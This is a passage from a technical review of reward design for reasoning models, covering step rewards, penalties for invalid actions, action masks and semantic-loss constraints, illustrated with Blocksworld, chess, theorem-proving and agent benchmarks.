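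When a model can't solve any of its training problems, step rewards are one of several ways to get training started. Using known solutions or easier problems can also work, and neither requires judging each step.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

The case for step rewards is stronger if the reasoning itself matters. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared process and outcome feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Outcome feedback produced similar answer accuracy with fewer labels, but keeping errors out of the reasoning required process feedback or a reward model that approximated it. They concluded that outcome feedback is enough where a reliable and complete test of the result exists, and that process feedback is better elsewhere.

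Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found many faulty steps in solutions that reached correct answers. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, they had models' reasoning translated into formal logic and checked by a solver, which disproved 39.3% of the steps in these solutions and 52.4% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers. Some of these failures may come from the translation, so the true shares could be lower. Their own method inserts the solver's feedback into the text while the model reasons, but the reinforcement learning reward covers only format, tool use and the final answer.

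Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, reward the intermediate claims directly, an approach they call verifiable process supervision. They first fine-tune a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a simple program can extract each claim. The total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{form}}+R_{\text{acc}}+\lambda\sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where the first two terms cover the format and the answer, and $r_k$ is the score for the $k$th type of claim. The weights $w_k$ sum to 1 and shift during training towards the types that the model still gets wrong most often.

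Their main test was chess. For each candidate move, the model had to generate details such as what the move captures, how play would continue and the resulting chance of winning. The researchers compared these with the output of the chess engine Stockfish. In the table, the win-rate error is the average gap between the model's and Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model recommends the move it rated highest.

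| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, supervised only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then outcome rewards | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then outcome and claim rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, supervised only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then outcome rewards | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
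| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then outcome and claim rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Outcome rewards made both models much better at choosing moves but worse at explaining them. After this training, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. The claim rewards prevented this without reducing accuracy. A 0.6-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on GSM8K. Its accuracy was 76.3% with claim rewards and 76.0% without them, but the share of its arithmetic claims that were correct was 90.5% with them and 65.8% without.

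These results agree with those of Uesato and colleagues, with two qualifications. The reward includes several of the quality measures, so some improvement on them was expected. The algorithm also adds the claim scores into one total for the whole answer, so a false claim lowers the reward of every token. The benefit therefore comes from a better objective rather than finer credit assignment.

The experiment by Palandye and colleagues suggests a different conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with five settings of $\lambda$. A step counted as correct if it matched a calculation in the reference solution, so a valid step from a different method would get no reward. They also penalised very long answers. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and examined the reasoning of four of the models on 45 of them.

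| Process weight $\lambda$ | Answer accuracy | Valid traces | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not given | not given |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not given | not given |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |

Here the process reward improved the answers by about 10 points over outcome rewards alone. The figures show that it lowered the step validity of the traces, although the abstract reports an increase. The process-only model had the fewest valid traces, roughly 10 out of 45, and the lowest share of matching steps, even though its training rewarded exactly that share. It also wrote the longest solutions, often with repeated steps and contradictions.

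Adding 10% outcome reward seems to have prevented this, but each result comes from a single training run. The dip at $\lambda=0.1$ could come from an interaction between the two rewards, as the researchers suspect, or from variation between runs. The safest conclusion is that scoring individual steps does not by itself keep a whole trace coherent.

The best-known large-scale use of such rewards grades whole proofs instead of scoring each step separately. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues train a language model to read a proof, list its faults and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. Another model checks that the listed faults are real, because the grader could otherwise give the right grade while inventing faults. The model that writes the proofs then earns a reward for the grade of its proof and for assessing its own work accurately.

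Using a great deal of computation per problem, the resulting system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The grade depends on whether the whole argument is sound, so a correct conclusion after a faulty step does not earn full marks. Like step verdicts, the grade therefore rewards sound reasoning, but it still assigns credit to the whole argument rather than to each step. The results support rewarding sound reasoning, but they provide little evidence about whether each step needs its own reward.

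### Finer signals from a teacher

Even a step can contain hundreds of tokens, of which perhaps one is wrong. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, divide a PRM's score within the step. They estimate how much the score would change if a blank replaced each token, and turn the sizes of these changes into weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. For a step with score $R_s$, token $i$ earns

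$$R_s+\eta\,w_iR_s,$$

and GRPO adds this to the ordinary advantage from the outcome. If the PRM gives an illegal move a score of −1, and the name of the block accounts for 80% of its effect on the score, then with the usual setting $\eta=0.5$ that token earns −1.4. One that had no effect still earns −1.

This raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% with outcome rewards to 53.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 26.4% to 35.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The comparison adds both a PRM and the division among tokens, so it does not show how much each contributes. The results suggest that a modern PRM can add more than the 1–2% that Setlur and colleagues reported for earlier PRMs, at least in models of these sizes.

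On-policy distillation does without a reward model. The solver writes an answer, and a teacher model computes the probability that it would have given to each token. The coefficient for token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

which is positive where the teacher finds the token more likely than the solver does. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with additional information in its prompt, such as a correct solution or an error message. Hübotter and colleagues develop this approach in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

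In the Blocksworld example, the solver gives "pick up A" a probability of 0.4 after unstacking C. If the same model gives it only 0.05 when shown VAL's message that the hand was not empty, the coefficient is $\log(0.05/0.4)\approx-2.1$. If the probability of "put down C" rises from 0.4 to 0.8, its coefficient is +0.69. This turns a single error message into a signal for every token, without a PRM or the need to divide the reasoning into steps.

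That makes self-distillation a strong alternative to step rewards where a checker or a worked solution is available but a good PRM is not. However, it only works if the model can use the hint, and a weak model may misread it and shift its probabilities the wrong way. The training signal also covers everything the hint changes, including wording and style. If the teacher, which sees the solution, would leave out the sentence "C is now in the hand", training discourages that sentence, even though it is true and the solver may need it to keep track of the blocks.

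## Penalising invalid operations during reinforcement learning

The rewards described so far are mostly given for something good, such as a valid step or a better chance of success. Trainers can also subtract reward for each invalid operation. A forbidden move is often easier to detect than progress, because whether a move is allowed depends only on the current state and the move itself. A program can detect that "pick up A" is illegal by checking whether C stands on A, but detecting that "pick up B" is a detour requires knowing which plans reach the goal and how long they are. Similarly, a program can use a clock to check whether an automated agent phoned a customer at midnight, but it is much harder to judge whether the call helped settle a billing dispute.

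### What a penalty changes

Suppose trainers keep the reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtract 0.5 from any plan that contains an invalid action. The group-relative advantages are in brackets.

| Plan | Outcome only | Outcome with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (reaches the goal) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.63) |
| P2 (illegal at step 1) | 0 (−0.58) | −0.5 (−0.82) |
| P3 (legal, wrong tower) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (0) |
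| P4 (illegal at step 2) | 0 (−0.58) | −0.5 (−0.82) |

Training no longer makes P3 less likely along with the outputs that break the rules. P3's advantage is exactly 0 only because a penalty of 0.5 happens to bring the group's mean reward to 0. A heavier penalty would make P3 more likely, and a lighter one would make it less likely.

Under GRPO, penalising illegal plans is equivalent to giving legal ones a bonus of the same size. Adding 0.5 to every reward in the last column turns the penalty into the bonus, and the advantages don't change because the algorithm subtracts the mean. Penalties and bonuses differ once trainers count individual steps. A bonus for each valid step favours long, padded plans, while a penalty for each invalid step favours short or even empty ones.

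### The inaction trap

In a group made up of P2, P3, P4 and an empty plan, none reaches the goal, so outcome rewards give no signal. With the penalty, the rewards are −0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0, and the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Training therefore reinforces the empty plan as strongly as P3. A smaller penalty would not help, because the normalisation cancels its size. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls this failure the inaction trap.

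An outcome reward prevents it only if the model succeeds often enough. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt reaches the goal, $v$ the chance that it contains an invalid action, and $p$ the penalty. An attempt earns $s-pv$ on average and an empty plan earns 0, so attempting the task pays only if

$$p<\frac{s}{v}.$$

For a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts and breaks a rule in 60%, any penalty above about 0.08 makes doing nothing the better policy. Once it succeeds in 60% and breaks a rule in 20%, the limit is 3. A penalty that would be harmless late in training can therefore stop a beginner from learning at all. (Some algorithms adjust the penalty's weight automatically as training proceeds.)

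Experiments in a simple strategy game show how narrow the useful range of penalties can be. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained small neural networks to harvest resources, rewarding them for each resource gathered and each one returned to base. On the smallest map, a penalty of 1 per invalid action produced agents that made no invalid moves but received no reward. A penalty of 0.1 gave an average return of 30, and 0.01 gave 40. On the three larger maps, where far more of the possible actions were invalid, no penalty they tried gave an average return above 1.

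### RLVP: a penalty alongside the outcome

Li and Shi designed their method for agents that act on someone's behalf, for example by phoning a bank. Li works at Pine AI, which builds such agents, and so has a commercial interest in the approach. The experiments use simulated tasks and benchmarks rather than real calls.

The method adds a rule engine to ordinary outcome rewards. The engine is a deterministic program that reads each action and the state before it. If the action breaks a rule, the engine attaches a penalty to that action's tokens. If the action fulfils a pending obligation, such as checking a customer's identity, the engine attaches a credit. In P4, the engine would penalise "pick up A" but not the legal first step. The algorithm normalises the rule scores and outcome rewards separately before combining them, because rare penalties could otherwise become negligible next to large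 differences in outcome.

Li and Shi focus on "outcome-neutral" rules, meaning that breaking them does not determine whether the task succeeds. In Blocksworld, by contrast, a simulator stops at an illegal move and the plan fails, so outcome rewards will eventually discourage illegal moves if the model sometimes succeeds. Outcome rewards will never discourage a phone call at midnight if the call helps complete the task, so a penalty adds the most when the rule is outcome-neutral.

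Li and Shi explain the benefit through the variance of rewards within a group. If $O$ is the outcome, $\Phi$ the score for the path and $w$ its weight, the total reward $R=O+w\Phi$ has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathrm{Var}(O)+w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)+2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

For P1 to P4, with $\Phi=-1$ for an illegal plan, $\Phi=0$ for a legal one and $w=0.5$, the three terms are 0.1875, 0.0625 and 0.125. When every plan in a group fails, or every plan succeeds, the first and last terms are 0, and the model can learn only from differences in $\Phi$. Penalties usually supply these differences early in training, because some attempts break a rule and others don't. Progress rewards supply them only if some attempts get further than others. A model with 30 billion parameters made 156 attempts at software repair, and none passed any hidden test, so a reward for the share of tests passed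 would have been 0 every time.

Variance is necessary for learning but does not guarantee that the model learns the right thing. The group with the empty plan has plenty of it, and half of the positive signal goes to doing nothing. Li and Shi's four design rules are mostly ways to prevent this:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because a model can avoid unproductive steps by taking none.
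2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the model has something to move towards.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes produces the compliant action, if necessary by adding a few scripted demonstrations, and choose a target that it cannot game.

The evidence for the second rule comes from theorem proving in Lean. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with five signals, three times each. A penalty for failed tactics, with no outcome reward or credit for progress, reduced success to about zero in every run. Adding the credit fully prevented this in one run, but the other two stayed at zero. The three signals without a penalty worked in every run. This is good evidence that a penalty alone is dangerous. But none of the five signals combined the penalty with a plain outcome reward, so evidence that an outcome reward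 fixes the problem has to come from other tasks.

One experiment shows why a model must sometimes try the compliant action before rewards can reinforce it. To write to a protected file, the model first had to read an access file and request permission, or the write would silently fail. It never tried this, so there was nothing to reward, and the success rate stayed at zero for every method based on rewards alone. After a single demonstration, the model succeeded on every new instance.

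Li and Shi also replaced the rule engine with the model's own judgement of its actions. This judge caught every violation, and only about 6% of the actions it flagged were valid. But after training with it, the model still made 0.94 violations per episode and had no successes, compared with 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33 after training with the rule engine. Li and Shi call the rule engine decisive on every seed, but its success rate had a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

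The most realistic test used TerminalBench, in which a model does tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The figures are averages over five training runs of Qwen3-4B.

| | With penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

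The difference in violations is far larger than the variation between runs. The model also took more productive actions than before, so it did not reduce violations by becoming passive. The difference in success is well within the variation between runs, but both success rates are so low that the test could hardly have detected a drop. It is not yet known whether the penalty would lower the success of a more capable model. On simpler tasks that Li and Shi built, success stayed high while the share of episodes without a violation rose from near zero to almost 100%, in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

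The approach helps less when the difficulty is understanding what someone wants. On an airline customer service benchmark, generic rules such as confirming before acting led to the inaction trap within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided it, but on average did no better than outcome rewards alone. These rules can be used to check whether a booking change is permitted, but not whether the customer asked for it.

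### What happens without the penalty

A penalty can also affect outputs that break no rule. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams. The reward for a valid diagram was the average of three scores between 0 and 1, which measured how well it followed the notation's rules (syntactic quality), how easy it was to read, and how closely it matched a reference diagram. An output that a program could not convert into a valid diagram received −1 in one version of the reward and 0 in the other.

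| Model and reward for invalid output | Syntactic quality | Readability | Match with reference | Valid outputs (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, −1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, −1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |

Removing the penalty made no significant difference to Llama's scores, but it led Qwen to produce nearly the same small diagram for every description. The diagram is easy to read but breaks about a quarter of the notation's rules. It also did worse on the three scores used in the reward, which average 0.754, compared with 0.793 for the model trained with the penalty. Training therefore seems to have got stuck at a mediocre solution rather than found a way to exploit the reward.

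Rombach and colleagues suggest that Llama already produced valid diagrams reliably after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty had no errors to correct. They argue that Qwen was less reliable, and that having to stay valid across many different descriptions kept it from settling on one template. Their own figures are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Before reinforcement learning, Llama produced a valid diagram for only 36 of the 105 descriptions and Qwen for 78. The template was also valid 104 times out of 105, so a penalty for invalid output would hardly have discouraged its use.

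Reward normalisation is another possible explanation. Suppose a group has three valid diagrams, with rewards of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and one invalid output. If the invalid output receives 0, the advantages are +0.73, +0.57, +0.42 and −1.72. If it receives −1, they are +0.64, +0.58, +0.51 and −1.73. The penalty barely changes the invalid output's advantage, but it more than halves the differences between the advantages of the valid diagrams. That could slow the drift towards whichever style of diagram scores slightly better at first.

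The effect might also be partly chance, because Rombach and colleagues trained each configuration only once. As a check, they ran two mathematically identical versions of the reward. When they skipped supervised fine-tuning, Llama's syntactic quality was 0.839 with one version and 0.664 with the other, a wider gap than the one they attribute to Qwen's penalty. However, Qwen also scored lower without the penalty (0.784) than with it (0.875) when they skipped supervised fine-tuning, which makes a real effect more likely for that model.

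### Rewards that depend on validity

Instead of subtracting a penalty, trainers can make validity a condition for earning anything else. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Every Step Counts*, do this for models that translate questions into database queries. The model can run trial queries before it gives its final one, and each trial query earns

$$r=I\,(1+\text{recall}).$$

Here $I$ is 0 if the query fails or repeats an earlier one, and 1 otherwise. Recall is the share of the values in the correct answer that appear in the query's result. A query that returns eight of ten needed values scores 1.8, a valid query that returns none of them scores 1, and a failed query scores 0. Although no score is negative, normalising these three gives advantages of +1.18, +0.09 and −1.27, so the zero acts as a penalty. Multiplying the two parts, rather than adding them, also prevents a model from collecting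 the recall reward again by repeating a successful query.

The full method, which also spreads credit between steps, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the BIRD benchmark from 66.2% with GRPO to 68.5%. Accuracy was 67.4% without the validity condition and 67.2% without recall. Only 1.8% of the trained model's trial queries failed or repeated an earlier one. One weakness is that recall ignores irrelevant values, so a query that returns a whole table can earn the full 2 points if the table contains the answer. Dai and colleagues tried measures that account for irrelevant values, but accuracy was lower, apparently because these measures discouraged useful exploration.

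A stricter design applies the condition to the whole group. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, train models to predict past events, such as court decisions, using only evidence from before a cutoff date. Any claim based on later information is a violation, because the model may simply be remembering what happened. If any answer in a group contains a violation, every answer in that group earns

$$e^{-0.5n},$$

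where $n$ is its number of violations. This is 1 for a clean answer, 0.61 for one violation and 0.37 for two. The quality of the predictions counts only when the whole group is clean. Zhang and Stadie argue that a weighted sum would fail because predictions vary so much in quality that the signal about violations would be lost in the normalisation.

This rule would give Blocksworld plans P1 and P3 a reward of 1 and P2 and P4 a reward of 0.61. The advantages would be +1, −1, +1 and −1, so P1's success in reaching the goal would have no effect on training. Clean groups can also be rare. If each answer has a 10% chance of containing a violation, a group of eight is clean only 43% of the time. Zhang and Stadie reduce the reward for answers with too little evidence or reasoning only in clean groups, so in other groups an answer with no evidence at all still earns the full reward.

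In tests on three prediction tasks with two models, the method reduced violations from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Predictions improved by 6–13% on tasks where the earlier evidence was informative and stayed about as good on the others. This kind of condition makes sense when a single violation makes the whole answer worthless, but in Blocksworld it would waste the few successes a weak model has.

### Penalties and masks

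A mask is a hard constraint that removes invalid actions before the model chooses. The network gives every action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Masking replaces the logit of each invalid action with a huge negative number, so its probability becomes practically 0. Suppose that after "unstack C from A", a model assigns probabilities of 0.4 to "put down C", 0.4 to the illegal "pick up A" and 0.2 to legal alternatives. With a mask, these become 0.67, 0 and 0.33.

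In the strategy game, masking was far more effective than penalties. Agents trained with a mask reached a return of 40 on all four maps, including the largest, where a randomly chosen unit had only a 0.3% chance of being one the agent could command. But these agents had not learned which actions were valid. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average return on the largest map fell to 17, and agents chose an invalid unit about 150 times per game of at most 200 moves. Masking sets the gradient for an invalid action's logit to zero, so training never directly lowers that logit.

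Penalising an invalid action makes it less likely, but the effect can spread to states where the action is valid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. "Pick up A" is illegal in P2 and P4, but P1 needs it as its third step. If the model has only produced P2, P3 and P4 so far, every update involving this action lowers its probability. Because all states share the same parameters, the action can also become less likely in the state where P1 needs it, before the model has ever reached that state.

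For a simplified network, they prove that the probability of such an action $a$ in an unvisited state $s^*$ is at most

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

after $T$ updates. Here $n$ is the number of possible actions, and $K_T$ is the total downward push, which is larger when the network represents visited and unvisited states in similar ways. With ten actions and $K_T=3$, the probability falls from 10% to at most 0.5%. The proof assumes that all actions start out equally likely, which is not true of a pretrained language model. Such a model may also distinguish better between states where a move is legal and states where it isn't, so the problem could be much milder there.

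Zabounidis and colleagues train the network with a mask and also train it to predict which actions are valid. After training, these predictions can replace the true mask. In their tests on games with complex rules, agents scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true one. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) also argues for learning the mask, because a penalty mixes fixed information about which actions are permitted with rewards that vary by chance, producing a single noisy signal.

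With language models, the mask can be part of the prompt. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) gives a model a chess position and a list of allowed moves, and applies a fixed penalty if it answers with anything else. This is a soft constraint, which approaches a hard one as the penalty grows without limit. If none of the model's eight answers is the best allowed move according to a chess engine, VAM removes the moves it tried from the list and asks again, for up to four rounds. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more new puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO training used the same penalty for invalid moves, so the gain came from trying a wider range of moves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether masks or penalties work better. It also doesn't show that the models learned the rules of chess, since the prompts always listed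 the legal moves.

Trainers can also mask individual tokens with a formal grammar, as Rombach and colleagues did when they tested their diagram models. The grammar guaranteed the right file structure in the output but could not enforce every rule of the notation, such as the ban on certain connections between different organisations' parts of a diagram. It made no clear difference to models that were already reliable after training, and modestly increased the number of valid diagrams from the weaker ones.

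## Soft constraints written into the training loss

A soft constraint is a term that trainers add to the ordinary training loss, which grows with the probability the model gives to rule-breaking outputs. They compute it from the probabilities themselves, so it provides a gradient even if the model never writes an illegal move. A penalty in reinforcement learning has no effect until the model writes such a move, and a mask blocks illegal moves without teaching the model to avoid them.

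### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced the best-known term of this kind. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all outputs $y$ that satisfy a rule $\alpha$ (written $y\models\alpha$):

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SL}}=-\log\sum_{y\models\alpha}p(y).$$

In the Blocksworld example, suppose that after "unstack C from A" the model gives probability 0.4 to "put down C", 0.1 each to "stack C on A" and "stack C on B", and 0.4 to the illegal "pick up A". The legal moves have a total probability of 0.6, so the loss is $-\log 0.6\approx 0.51$.

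Unlikelihood training can shift probability from one illegal move, "pick up A", to another, "pick up B". This shift would not lower the semantic loss, which depends only on the probability of legal moves.

The imitation loss also doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal alternatives to the demonstrated move. Two models might both give probability 0.4 to "put down C", while one spreads the remaining 0.6 over legal moves and the other puts it all on illegal ones. The imitation loss is $-\log 0.4\approx 0.92$ for both, but the semantic loss is 0 for the first and 0.92 for the second.

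However, the semantic loss measures only whether moves are legal, not whether they make progress. It falls to zero if the 0.4 on "pick up A" moves to "stack C on A", which undoes the previous step. The gradient raises the scores of legal moves in proportion to their current probabilities, so the score of "put down C" rises four times as much as that of either stacking move only because its probability was already four times as high. The ordinary loss is still needed to train the model to choose moves that lead to the goal.

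*Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related weakness. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all valid outputs has a semantic loss of zero, but its predictions don't indicate which output is right. The paper adds a second loss term that concentrates the probability on fewer of the valid outputs. In Blocksworld, this would push the model towards a single legal move, though that move might still be wrong.

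Xu and colleagues defined their loss for networks that give a separate probability to each of several yes-or-no facts. Suppose a network, given a picture of the blocks, assigns 0.9 to "the hand holds C" and 0.3 to "the hand is empty", and the rule is that exactly one of these is true. Two combinations satisfy the rule, with a total probability of $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$, so the loss is $-\ln 0.66\approx0.42$.

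They proved that this is the only loss, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements, one of which is that a stricter rule must never give a lower loss. Two ways of writing the same rule therefore always give the same loss, unlike in methods based on fuzzy logic, where statements have degrees of truth.

A rule can also provide a training signal for unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. Most of that gain probably came from making the classifier's predictions more confident, since a plain penalty on uncertainty raised accuracy to 96.3%.

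### Rules about whole texts

For a single Blocksworld move, a program can list the legal options and add up their probabilities. Longer outputs have too many combinations to list. If the parts of the output are independent, software can compile the rule into a circuit of AND and OR gates. It then feeds in the probabilities, multiplying at the AND gates and adding at the OR gates. The circuit computes each shared part of the problem only once. For some rules the circuit is too large to build, but for many it is manageable.

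Language models don't have this independence. The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the same part of the rule has a different probability after every possible beginning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, note that even computing the probability of a particular token at a later position is intractable in general.

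Their pseudo-semantic loss restricts the calculation to the neighbourhood of a text that the model has just written. For each position in this sample, the algorithm tries every possible token while keeping the rest fixed, and rescales the probabilities of the resulting texts so that they sum to 1. It then treats the positions as independent, which makes the circuit usable again:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pseudo}}=-\log\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\sum_{\tilde y\models\alpha}\prod_i p(\tilde y_i\mid y_{-i}).$$

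Here $y$ is the sample, $y_{-i}$ is the sample without its $i$th token, and $\tilde y$ is a variant of it.

Suppose the sample is plan P4 and each step is a single token. To assess the second step, the algorithm keeps the third step, "stack A on B", fixed. If the model continues with "stack A on B" 90% of the time after the illegal move "pick up A" and 5% of the time after any other move, the probability is $0.4\times0.9=0.36$ with the illegal move and $0.6\times0.05=0.03$ with any other. The illegal move's share is $0.36/0.39\approx0.92$, although the model originally gave it a probability of 0.4. A faulty sample therefore produces a much larger loss than the exact calculation would, and only averaging over many samples evens this out.

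The gains on puzzles were modest. With this loss, a small recurrent network correctly filled in ten missing Sudoku cells in 28.2% of puzzles, compared with 22.4% without it, so most of its grids still broke a rule. On maps from the game Warcraft II, the loss raised another network's share of valid paths from 76.6% to 79.0% and its share of shortest paths from 62.0% to 66.0%.

The researchers also tested the loss on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), using a rule against a list of offensive words. They added the loss to an existing method that fine-tunes the model on its own non-toxic text. The table gives the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. The ban sets the probability of every listed word to zero when the model generates text.

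| Training | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Toxic prompts, with word ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 67.3% | 57.9% |
| Non-toxic text | 14.1% | 35.7% | 27.1% |
| Non-toxic text and pseudo-semantic loss | 9.8% | 20.1% | 18.7% |

On toxic prompts, the soft term alone (20.1%) worked better than adding the ban to the existing method (27.1%), even though only the ban guarantees that the listed words never appear. Text can be toxic without containing these words, and training with the soft term seems to have made such text rarer too. GPT-2 predicted ordinary text slightly less well than before fine-tuning, but no worse than with the existing method alone.

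### Consistency between answers

A language model can also contradict itself across separate questions. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) found that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. They applied the semantic loss to such answers. They take the probability of each fact from a single token, such as "yes", and treat the answers to different questions as independent, so they can compute the sum exactly.

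One of their rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal. Suppose the model gives probability 0.9 to the first statement and 0.3 to the second. The rule fails only if the first is true and the second false, so the probability of satisfying it is $1-0.9\times0.7=0.37$, and the loss is 0.99. Training can reduce this loss by raising the probability that daffodils are mortal, but also by lowering the probability that they are flowers. If the first probability falls to 0.1 and the second stays at 0.3, the loss is only 0.07.

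Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by including the known truth of the first statement in the rule. The rule is then satisfied only if both statements are true, and the loss becomes $-\log(0.9\times0.3)\approx1.31$. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly argues that consistency training in general also needs a loss on individual answers, because otherwise a model can become consistent in a trivial way.

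The researchers first fine-tuned Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven entities and rules connecting them, withholding the facts that appeared only as conclusions. They then tested it on a separate set of 12,636 facts about 85 entities. Its consistency with the implications rose from 0.83 to 0.99, and its F1 score for the facts from 0.81 to 0.96. An earlier system that corrects the model's answers with an external solver scored 0.91 on both.

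Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reduced the F1 score to 0.03. About 90% of the statements were false, and the model learned to deny nearly everything. When the training data included 75% of all the facts, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the semantic loss. The rules therefore helped mainly by filling in facts missing from the training data.

In experiments with Llama 2, the model's consistency depended heavily on which rules the training included. In the table, negation is the share of cases in which the model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The average also includes three other consistency scores.

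| Model and training | Facts (F1) | Implication | Negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prompted | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 7B, prompted to reason first | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 70B, prompted | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 7B, fine-tuned on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7B, implication rules | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 7B, implication and negation rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

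The model trained only on implications became almost perfect at them, but gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. It had apparently learned to ignore the word "not". Adding negation rules fixed this but somewhat lowered the other scores.

Two further tests measured transfer to other collections of facts. In the first, Calanzone and colleagues trained the 7B model on rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower ones. The F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and implication consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.80. But consistency on reversed implications, such as inferring that something is not an organism because it is not a living thing, fell from 0.84 to 0.59. This is reasonable evidence that knowledge about a class carried over to its members, but not that the model had learned implication as a general rule.

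The second test used chains of several implications from a science dataset, with no further training. The models trained on implication rules were more consistent than the original model. However, every statement in these chains was true, and the test counted an error only when a model accepted the premises and rejected the conclusion. A model that answered "true" to everything would therefore have scored perfectly. This makes the result hard to interpret, although the task is the closest of the three to multi-step reasoning. None of the three tests measured whether the models wrote valid steps.

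Consistency training can also change the training data instead of the loss. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a method called REPAIR, which combines noisy comparisons between items into a ranking and fine-tunes the model on comparisons that agree with that ranking.

More capable models still contradict themselves. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly but was consistent across reworded versions in only 86.6% of cases. Questions about quantifiers, such as "all" and "some", caused much of the inconsistency. Without them, and with reasoning enabled, consistency was 97.7%.

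### Choosing the weight

Trainers normally add the semantic loss to the ordinary loss with a weight $w$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{task}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SL}}.$$

If every training example obeys the rule, the two terms are compatible in principle, because a model that reproduces the examples perfectly also has a semantic loss of zero. In practice, training stops well short of that, and the weight on the semantic loss affects what the model learns first. Violations remain if the weight is too small, but too large a weight can interfere with learning the task.

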